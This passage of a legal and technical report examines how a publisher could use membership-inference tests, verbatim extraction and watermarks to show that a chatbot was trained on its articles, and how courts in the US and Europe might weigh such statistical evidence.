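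The control experiments were reassuring. In a novel published after its training data ended, Llama 3.1 assigned a probability of at least one in 10¹⁵ only to 50-token passages from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced passages from one such book, but these were quotations from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

Commercial models can reproduce books too, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These are the best results for each model, under different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. Across eleven books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

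The successful extractions were of famous books, which probably appear in training data many times, whole or in fragments, unlike a report of a county court hearing. The publisher has the best chance of extracting an article if the company trained on a small fine-tuning set for several passes, which increases verbatim recall. Failure to extract an article doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on it, because models don't memorise everything they train on and may be unlikely to produce a passage they have memorised.

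*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* shows how wide this last gap can be. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a novel that Dan Brown published after the training cutoff to set the threshold for memorisation. By that threshold, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% of the book consisted of passages that someone could expect to extract within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorised text was detectable only through token probabilities, and some of it would have taken longer than the age of the universe to generate.

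Verbatim output also doesn't show who trained on the text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning commercial models on one novelist's books led them to reproduce long passages by other authors, which they must have learned in pretraining. If the legal chatbot recites one of the publisher's articles, the base model's developer may have been the one who trained on it. This is possible even if the base model doesn't recite the article, since fine-tuning can bring out text that a model would not otherwise produce. The expert should therefore compare the probabilities that the base model and the chatbot assign to the passage, as the reference ratio does.

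### Which evidence the publisher can use

The publisher planted no marks in the 1,000 articles already in dispute, so for those it can try only extraction and a membership test. It can mark everything it publishes from now on. If the company keeps collecting articles for new versions of the chatbot, those marks may provide the proof in a later version that the current one lacks. The table compares the options.

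| Evidence | Who can use it | When to prepare it | Access to the chatbot | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier or trap | An owner who can add hidden text | Before publication | Token probabilities | The model trained on the marked page or a copy, with an exact limit on false positives |
| Invisible marks | An owner with at least 40 or 50 documents per mark | Before publication | Text answers that preserve the characters | The same, but tested only on LoRA fine-tunes |
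| Watermarked wording | An owner willing to reword its texts | Before publication | Predictions at every position, or about 20,000 answers for word pairs | The model trained on the marked collection, but not on which document |
| Verbatim extraction | Anyone who has the text | No preparation | Text answers | The model memorised the passage, from some source and at some stage of training |
| Reference-calibrated membership test | Anyone with the text, a suitable reference model and matched unused texts | No preparation, though unpublished texts help | Token probabilities | The text is more probable than expected, with an error rate that depends on the comparison |

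## How would a court weigh a positive result?

Courts have almost no experience weighing membership tests. In the main lawsuits over AI training up to December 2026, claimants relied on download records, dataset files and the companies' own admissions, and no expert appears to have offered a membership test. A US judge would probably admit a well-run test of a fine-tuned chatbot but expect other evidence as well. The same result could be more useful to the publisher earlier in the case, when it is asking to see the company's files.

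### What has proved copying so far

In the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors against the developer of the Claude chatbots, the judge relied entirely on documents and company admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour, as Ertan and colleagues point out. He held that training on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Whether a book qualified for payment depended largely on whether it was among the files Anthropic had downloaded.

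Meta won on fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes that result to poor lawyering. The plaintiffs' expert could not get Meta's model to reproduce more than about 50 words of their books, but this did not help Meta deny the copying, because its downloads were on record.

The lawsuits that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI in New York were still awaiting a ruling in early November 2026, judging by CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), a trade association's argument for fair use. In a September brief, the authors (Class Plaintiffs, 2026) write that the defendants do not dispute copying their works. Their evidence includes records of downloads from the pirate site Library Genesis and statements by staff. They also say that OpenAI deleted its Library Genesis files in 2022 because of legal concerns,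 but that records from the deletion survive. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges using books from the site to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, denies using them for the other models in the case, and argues that this was fair use.

The newspapers have more to prove, because they assert rights in 10.8 million articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports OpenAI's argument that the newspapers' own experts count only 6.3 million of these as used in training, which leaves about 4.5 million without evidence of copying. At a 1% false-positive rate, a membership test would flag about 45,000 of those 4.5 million articles if OpenAI had used none of them. At the detection rate from the OLMo 2 experiment, it would flag about 171,000 if OpenAI had trained on each of them once. An expert might be able to estimate roughly how many of the articles OpenAI had used,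 but could hardly identify which ones.

The case closest to the publisher's is *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in which authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. The companies admit in the *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026) that they fine-tuned the model MPT-7B-StoryWriter on fiction from Books3, a dataset of pirated books. The fine-tuned model and its base model are both public, so an expert could have computed the reference ratio, but the admission made that unnecessary.

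The authors allege that Databricks copied their books while developing DBRX, a later model, but not that the books were in its final training data. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim go ahead in his *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026). Even a perfect membership test of the released model could come out negative without disproving the alleged copying.

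In two European rulings from November 2025, the training was also admitted or undisputed. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court compared song lyrics from the training data with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the models had memorised them, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the developer accepted that it had trained its image generator on at least some of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the London trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, which a membership test could not have shown either.

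One American judge has used reasoning close to a calibrated comparison. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a legal publisher accused Ross, a start-up, of training a search tool on the publisher's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points in court rulings. A contractor had written training questions for Ross, and a question might resemble a headnote because both drew on the same ruling. Judge Stephanos Bibas held in 2025 that a question that looked more like the headnote than like the ruling was strong circumstantial evidence of copying. He used the ruling as a reference for how much resemblance to expect without copying.

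The Third Circuit has since rejected Ross's fair use defence on appeal, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. That is encouraging for a publisher of legal news, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges expressly said they were not deciding a generative AI case.

### Would a judge admit the test?

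Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The side that calls a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a list of things to consider:

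- whether anyone can test the method, and has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it.

Bibas (2023), in *Memorandum Opinion*, an earlier ruling on the experts in the Ross case, boiled the requirements down to qualification, reliability and fit.

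The reference ratio and LiRA do well on the first two points. Researchers have run them on thousands of models and published the failures along with the successes. The company's expert would reply that the published experiments used other models and texts. The publisher's expert could largely answer this objection with the simulated fine-tunes described earlier.

The error rate would cause the most trouble. Under *Daubert*, courts consider the "known or potential" rate, so an expert who can only estimate it is not automatically excluded. The quality of the estimate depends mostly on whether the expert could repeat the company's training, as discussed earlier. A judge would probably exclude a 1% rate that an expert took from a paper about Wikipedia passages and applied to this chatbot.

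*The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, suggests requiring an accuser to state a minimum true-positive rate α and a maximum false-positive rate β, both over repeated trainings with and without the protected material. When a test meets those terms, a positive result is at least α/β times as likely if the company used the material as if it did not. With rates of 38% and 1%, it is at least 38 times as likely.

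The company gets a matching defence. It can try to prove that no test with a false-positive rate of β could detect real use more than α of the time. Differentially private training, which limits what a model can learn from any one text, provides such a proof because it caps α at

e^ε × β + δ,

where ε and δ measure how strict the training was. With ε at 1, β at 1% and δ close to zero, the cap is 2.7%, so a positive result would be at most 2.7 times as likely if the company had used the text. The guarantee has to cover every version of the text in the data, though.

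No standard specifies which reference model, threshold or comparison articles an expert must use, and two experts who chose differently could reach opposite results from the same chatbot. The publisher's expert should therefore write down the whole procedure, and ideally lodge it with the court, before scoring any disputed article. The other side may also ask for details of how the evidence was produced. The New York Times's complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it.

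General acceptance is the weakest point. The company's lawyers could cite Zhang and colleagues, who state in their paper's title that membership inference cannot prove training, and Ertan and colleagues, who call the tests "insufficient, on their own" for copyright auditing. But an expert who had retrained the chatbot from the company's files could also cite Zhang and colleagues, since they accept tests run that way. Acceptance therefore depends on which version of the test the expert ran, so asking whether scientists accept membership inference in general would not help the judge.

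Fit is the easiest requirement to overlook. If near-copies of an article are in circulation, the test does not support an expert's claim that the model was trained on that exact article.

The judge in the Mosaic case may soon rule on a related method. The plaintiffs, who are authors, hired an expert who used ChatGPT to judge whether the defendants' models had memorised the books. The defendants say that repeating a chatbot's answers does not make someone an expert (Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026)), and the plaintiffs say that the method easily meets the required standard (Mealey's *Authors* (2026)). A case-tracking site lists the hearing for 18 December 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*). A calibrated test is far easier to defend because anyone with the models can measure its error rate.

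### Evidence from a machine without an expert

Suppose an employee of the publisher pastes articles into a commercial detection tool and prints the results, and nobody in the courtroom can explain how the tool works. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules of evidence. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), he writes that Rule 702 covers AI that a testifying expert relies on but does not clearly apply to AI output offered without an expert.

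The federal rules committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated output to the standards of Rule 702. After a public comment period from August 2025 to February 2026, the committee recommended no action for now and rewrote the draft. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require advance notice to the other side. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for October 2026. Even if the proposal moves forward, it cannot take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

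The draft rule would change little for a publisher that hires a qualified expert. But the committee's explanatory note lists the danger of "function creep", the use of a process for purposes its makers did not intend. That danger applies to membership inference, which is borrowed from privacy auditing.

German civil courts have no equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing. The judge normally appoints the expert, weighs the report freely with the other evidence, and must be personally convinced with enough certainty to silence reasonable doubts in practice. An American civil claimant has to show only that a fact is more likely than not. An 83% chance that the company used an article might therefore be enough for a jury in New York but not for a judge in Munich.

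### What a ratio of 93 is worth

In the earlier worked example, the chatbot's score on one article was 93 times as likely if the company had trained on the article as if it had not. To turn that into a probability of use, the court needs to know how likely use was before the test. The rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

If the other evidence puts the chance of use at 1 in 20, the odds are 1 to 19. The test result multiplies them by 93, giving odds of 93 to 19, or a probability of 83%. If the chance beforehand was 1 in 500, the odds become 93 to 499, a probability of 16%. The table adds the other two documents from that example, the notice of holiday hours and the interview with a retired judge.

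| Chance of use before the test | Interview (ratio 1.6) | Holiday notice (ratio 6) | Article (ratio 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 8% | 24% | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 62% | 86% | 99% |

A lawyer who knew only the p-values, which are equal, would present the holiday notice and the article as equally damning.

For this article, a positive test raises the probability that the company used it past 50% if the chance beforehand was at least 1 in 94. Ordinary evidence can raise the chance to that level. If the publisher's server logs show the company's crawler fetching the article, and such a log entry is about 26 times as likely when the company used the article as when it did not, the log raises a starting chance of 1 in 500 to 1 in 20. The test then raises it to 83%. Neither piece of evidence would have raised it past 50% by itself. Their effects can be multiplied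 because the two kinds of evidence can go wrong in unrelated ways. A crawler may fetch a page that the company later discards, and a chatbot may score highly on a page that the company never fetched.

The ratio of 93 is itself an estimate. If the reference models trained on random halves of one pool of text, Jälkö and colleagues' correction doubles their variance, which cuts the ratio to about 9 and the 83% to 31%. The expert should give the court the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions produce. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal in England criticised an expert's likelihood ratio for shoe prints because the data behind it were too uncertain.

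Most experts will probably report a threshold instead of a ratio, and say that the article was flagged at a 1% false-positive rate. A listener can easily mistake this for a 99% chance that the company is guilty. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of a flag if the company is innocent with the chance that the company is innocent given a flag.

If one of 500 legal chatbots was trained on the article, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about five of the other 499. If the test matched the best laboratory results, it would flag the one trained on the article 38% of the time. Over many repetitions, only about 7% of the flagged chatbots would have been trained on the article, even though the 1% rate is correct. The same problem applies if the publisher tested only one chatbot, because the weight of a positive result depends on how strongly the other evidence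 singled that chatbot out.

The company's lawyers would make the opposite mistake if they argued that the flag has no value as evidence because five innocent chatbots would also be flagged. The flag raised the probability from 0.2% to 7%, and the same flag could settle a case that also had good server logs.

### Why ten articles are not ten times the evidence

The ratios for several articles can be multiplied together only if, for a company that never used the articles, a high score on one does not make a high score on another more likely. If that condition holds, ten of the publisher's articles with a ratio of 93 each would give a combined ratio of about 5 × 10¹⁹, which would be very strong evidence.

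Articles from one publisher fail that condition. A company might have licensed a news agency's versions of the same reports, or trained so heavily on a rival's coverage of the same courts that all the publisher's articles became predictable. Let q be the chance of some shared innocent cause of this kind, and suppose that it would produce scores as high as real use would. If R is the product of the separate ratios, the articles are together worth

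1 / (q + (1 − q)/R).

With q at 1%, one article gives a likelihood ratio of 48 instead of 93, two give 99 instead of 8,649, and ten give 100. The combined ratio never exceeds 1/q, however many articles the publisher adds. If the chance of use was 1 in 500 before this evidence, all ten articles raise it to only 17%.

Pooling articles into a single collection-level test has the same limit, because averaging does not remove a shared cause. After the first few articles, the expert gains more by reducing q than by testing more articles. The expert can reduce q by excluding syndicated stories, choosing comparison articles that the same innocent causes would affect, and asking the company what else it licensed. The expert's own mistakes, such as testing the wrong model file, also count towards q, and repeating the test on 1,000 articles would not reveal them.

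In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction after a prosecutor had used this kind of multiplication. He assigned made-up probabilities to features of a robber and his companion, including the robber's beard and moustache, and multiplied them to get 1 in 12 million. This treated the features as independent, although men with beards often have moustaches too.

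### Using the result at different stages

The strength of evidence a claimant needs changes over the course of a lawsuit. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) describes AI copyright litigation as moving from motions to dismiss, where courts decide whether the claimants have properly stated a claim, to summary judgment, where judges have evidence before them. The table shows what a positive membership test could do for the publisher in a US federal court.

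| Stage | What the publisher has to show | What a positive result could do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Facts that make the claim plausible | Help the claim survive a motion to dismiss |
| Discovery (compulsory disclosure) | That what it asks for is relevant and proportionate | Justify asking for particular files, the training recipe or the weights |
| Summary judgment | No real dispute of fact if the publisher asks for judgment; a real dispute if the company does | Rarely win the case, but perhaps stop the company from winning |
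| Trial | That use is more likely than not | Support the other evidence, if the judge admits it |

At the complaint stage, the judge assumes that the publisher's factual allegations are true and asks whether they allow a reasonable inference that the company is liable. In the Mosaic case, Judge Breyer first dismissed the claim over DBRX but said that the plaintiffs could try again if discovery turned up supporting facts. They could get that discovery because they already had a claim over earlier models. The publisher has only one chatbot to complain about, so it needs facts before it can get the files that contain them. A collection-level test with matched comparison articles is one of the few kinds of evidence it can produce by itself, if it can get the chatbot's token probabilities.

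The test should be most useful in discovery, which is expensive and which companies resist. By March 2026, the parties in the OpenAI litigation had produced more than a million documents and conducted over 180 depositions, and they expected to serve 35 to 40 expert reports, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026). A legal news publisher cannot litigate on that scale. A positive test gives it grounds for a much narrower request, such as a text search of one fine-tuning dataset, which would put little burden on the company.

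Even a simple request for information about training data can lead to a long dispute. In a joint letter in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the two sides reported an impasse over producing certain datasets and confirming whether Google had used them. In the OpenAI case, the News Plaintiffs (2026) have asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its training data. An independent test would let a claimant check such answers. If the company reports that its files contain none of the articles, but the chatbot strongly favours them over matched unused articles, the publisher has a specific reason to ask for the retraining experiment described earlier.

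The publisher should also ask for the chatbot as it was when the dispute began, because a filter added since then may stop it from reciting anything, even though its weights have not changed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reciting protected text.

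A court may bar a claimant's chosen expert from seeing the defendant's confidential material. Artists suing the image company Stability AI chose a University of Chicago professor who had built tools to protect pictures from AI training. The company argued that this work put him in competition with its models, and the court denied him access (Internet Cases' *Court bars expert from accessing AI source code*). Researchers who develop membership tests could face the same objection, which a neutral expert appointed by the court would avoid.

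A positive result helps the publisher more in opposing summary judgment than in winning it. If the publisher moves for summary judgment on the basis of its test, the company needs only a competent expert who disputes the error rate to send the question to trial. If the company moves for it because the publisher has no evidence of copying, as OpenAI does for the 4.5 million articles, the publisher can respond with the same test and needs to persuade the judge only that a reasonable jury could believe it.

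The test matters most at trial if the company's files no longer exist. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Without proof of that intent, the publisher might have little more than its server logs and the test result.

In a derivation dispute, the developer can bring much stronger statistical evidence to each of these stages. If a training-order test gives a p-value of 10⁻⁸, the rival could hardly attribute the result to chance and would do better to dispute the licence than the statistics. The rule about combining evidence still applies, with q now representing the possibility that the training log is forged or mistaken.

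### Disclosure duties and presumptions of use

Legislators have begun to require developers to disclose some of the information the test is used to find. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In the European Commission's template, providers list the largest sources of scraped text by website, but not by page. The publisher could learn that a developer had scraped its site, but not which articles it had taken.

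The duty may not apply to the chatbot company. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A LoRA fine-tune uses a tiny fraction of that. The publisher might still find the base model's summary useful, since it could show that the base model's developer had already trained on the site.

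California's law on training-data transparency, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and comes closer to the publisher's problem. It covers companies that substantially modify a generative AI system for public use, including by fine-tuning. They must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data include copyrighted material, whether the company bought or licensed the data, and when they were collected. The summary would not prove that the company used a given article, but a mention of "licensed and public legal news" would raise the odds of that before the test. The collection dates would also help the expert choose comparison articles that the company could not have had.

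Some proposals would shift the burden of proof. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would create a rebuttable presumption that an AI provider had used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. In a non-binding resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament called for a rebuttable presumption of use when a provider has not met its transparency duties. In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on its work subpoena the training records. A developer that ignored the subpoena would be presumed to have copied the work.

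A membership test would help a publisher much more under a rule like the French one, which requires only a plausible indication instead of a probability above 50%. This lower standard is reasonable when the accused company still has its training files and can answer quickly, but it is harsh on a small company that deleted them for ordinary reasons.

The rule would also need a sensible threshold. A publisher that tests 1,000 articles will almost certainly get at least one flag from any chatbot, whether or not the chatbot was trained on them. A court that accepted a single flag as an indication of use would in effect presume that every developer had used the articles. It could avoid this by requiring a result for the whole collection, measured against comparison articles, or clearly more flags than chance would produce.

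Copyleft licences let anyone use a piece of code on condition that they share what they build from it on the same terms. Programmers have proposed a Contextual Copyleft AI licence that would extend this condition to models trained on the code. Proof that a company had used one programmer's files could then oblige it to release the whole model. The company would therefore contest every assumption behind a membership inference test, starting with whose copy of the code it had trained on.

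The force of such a licence also depends on whether the training was fair use, which no membership test can show. If it was, the company did not need the programmer's permission, and the licence can bind it only as a contract that the company agreed to. The legal publisher is in a better position because it sells access on terms that its customers accept. If the company was a subscriber, the publisher can sue for breach of those terms whether or not the training was fair use, although the company may argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. If the company got the articles from somebody else's copy, the terms may not bind it.
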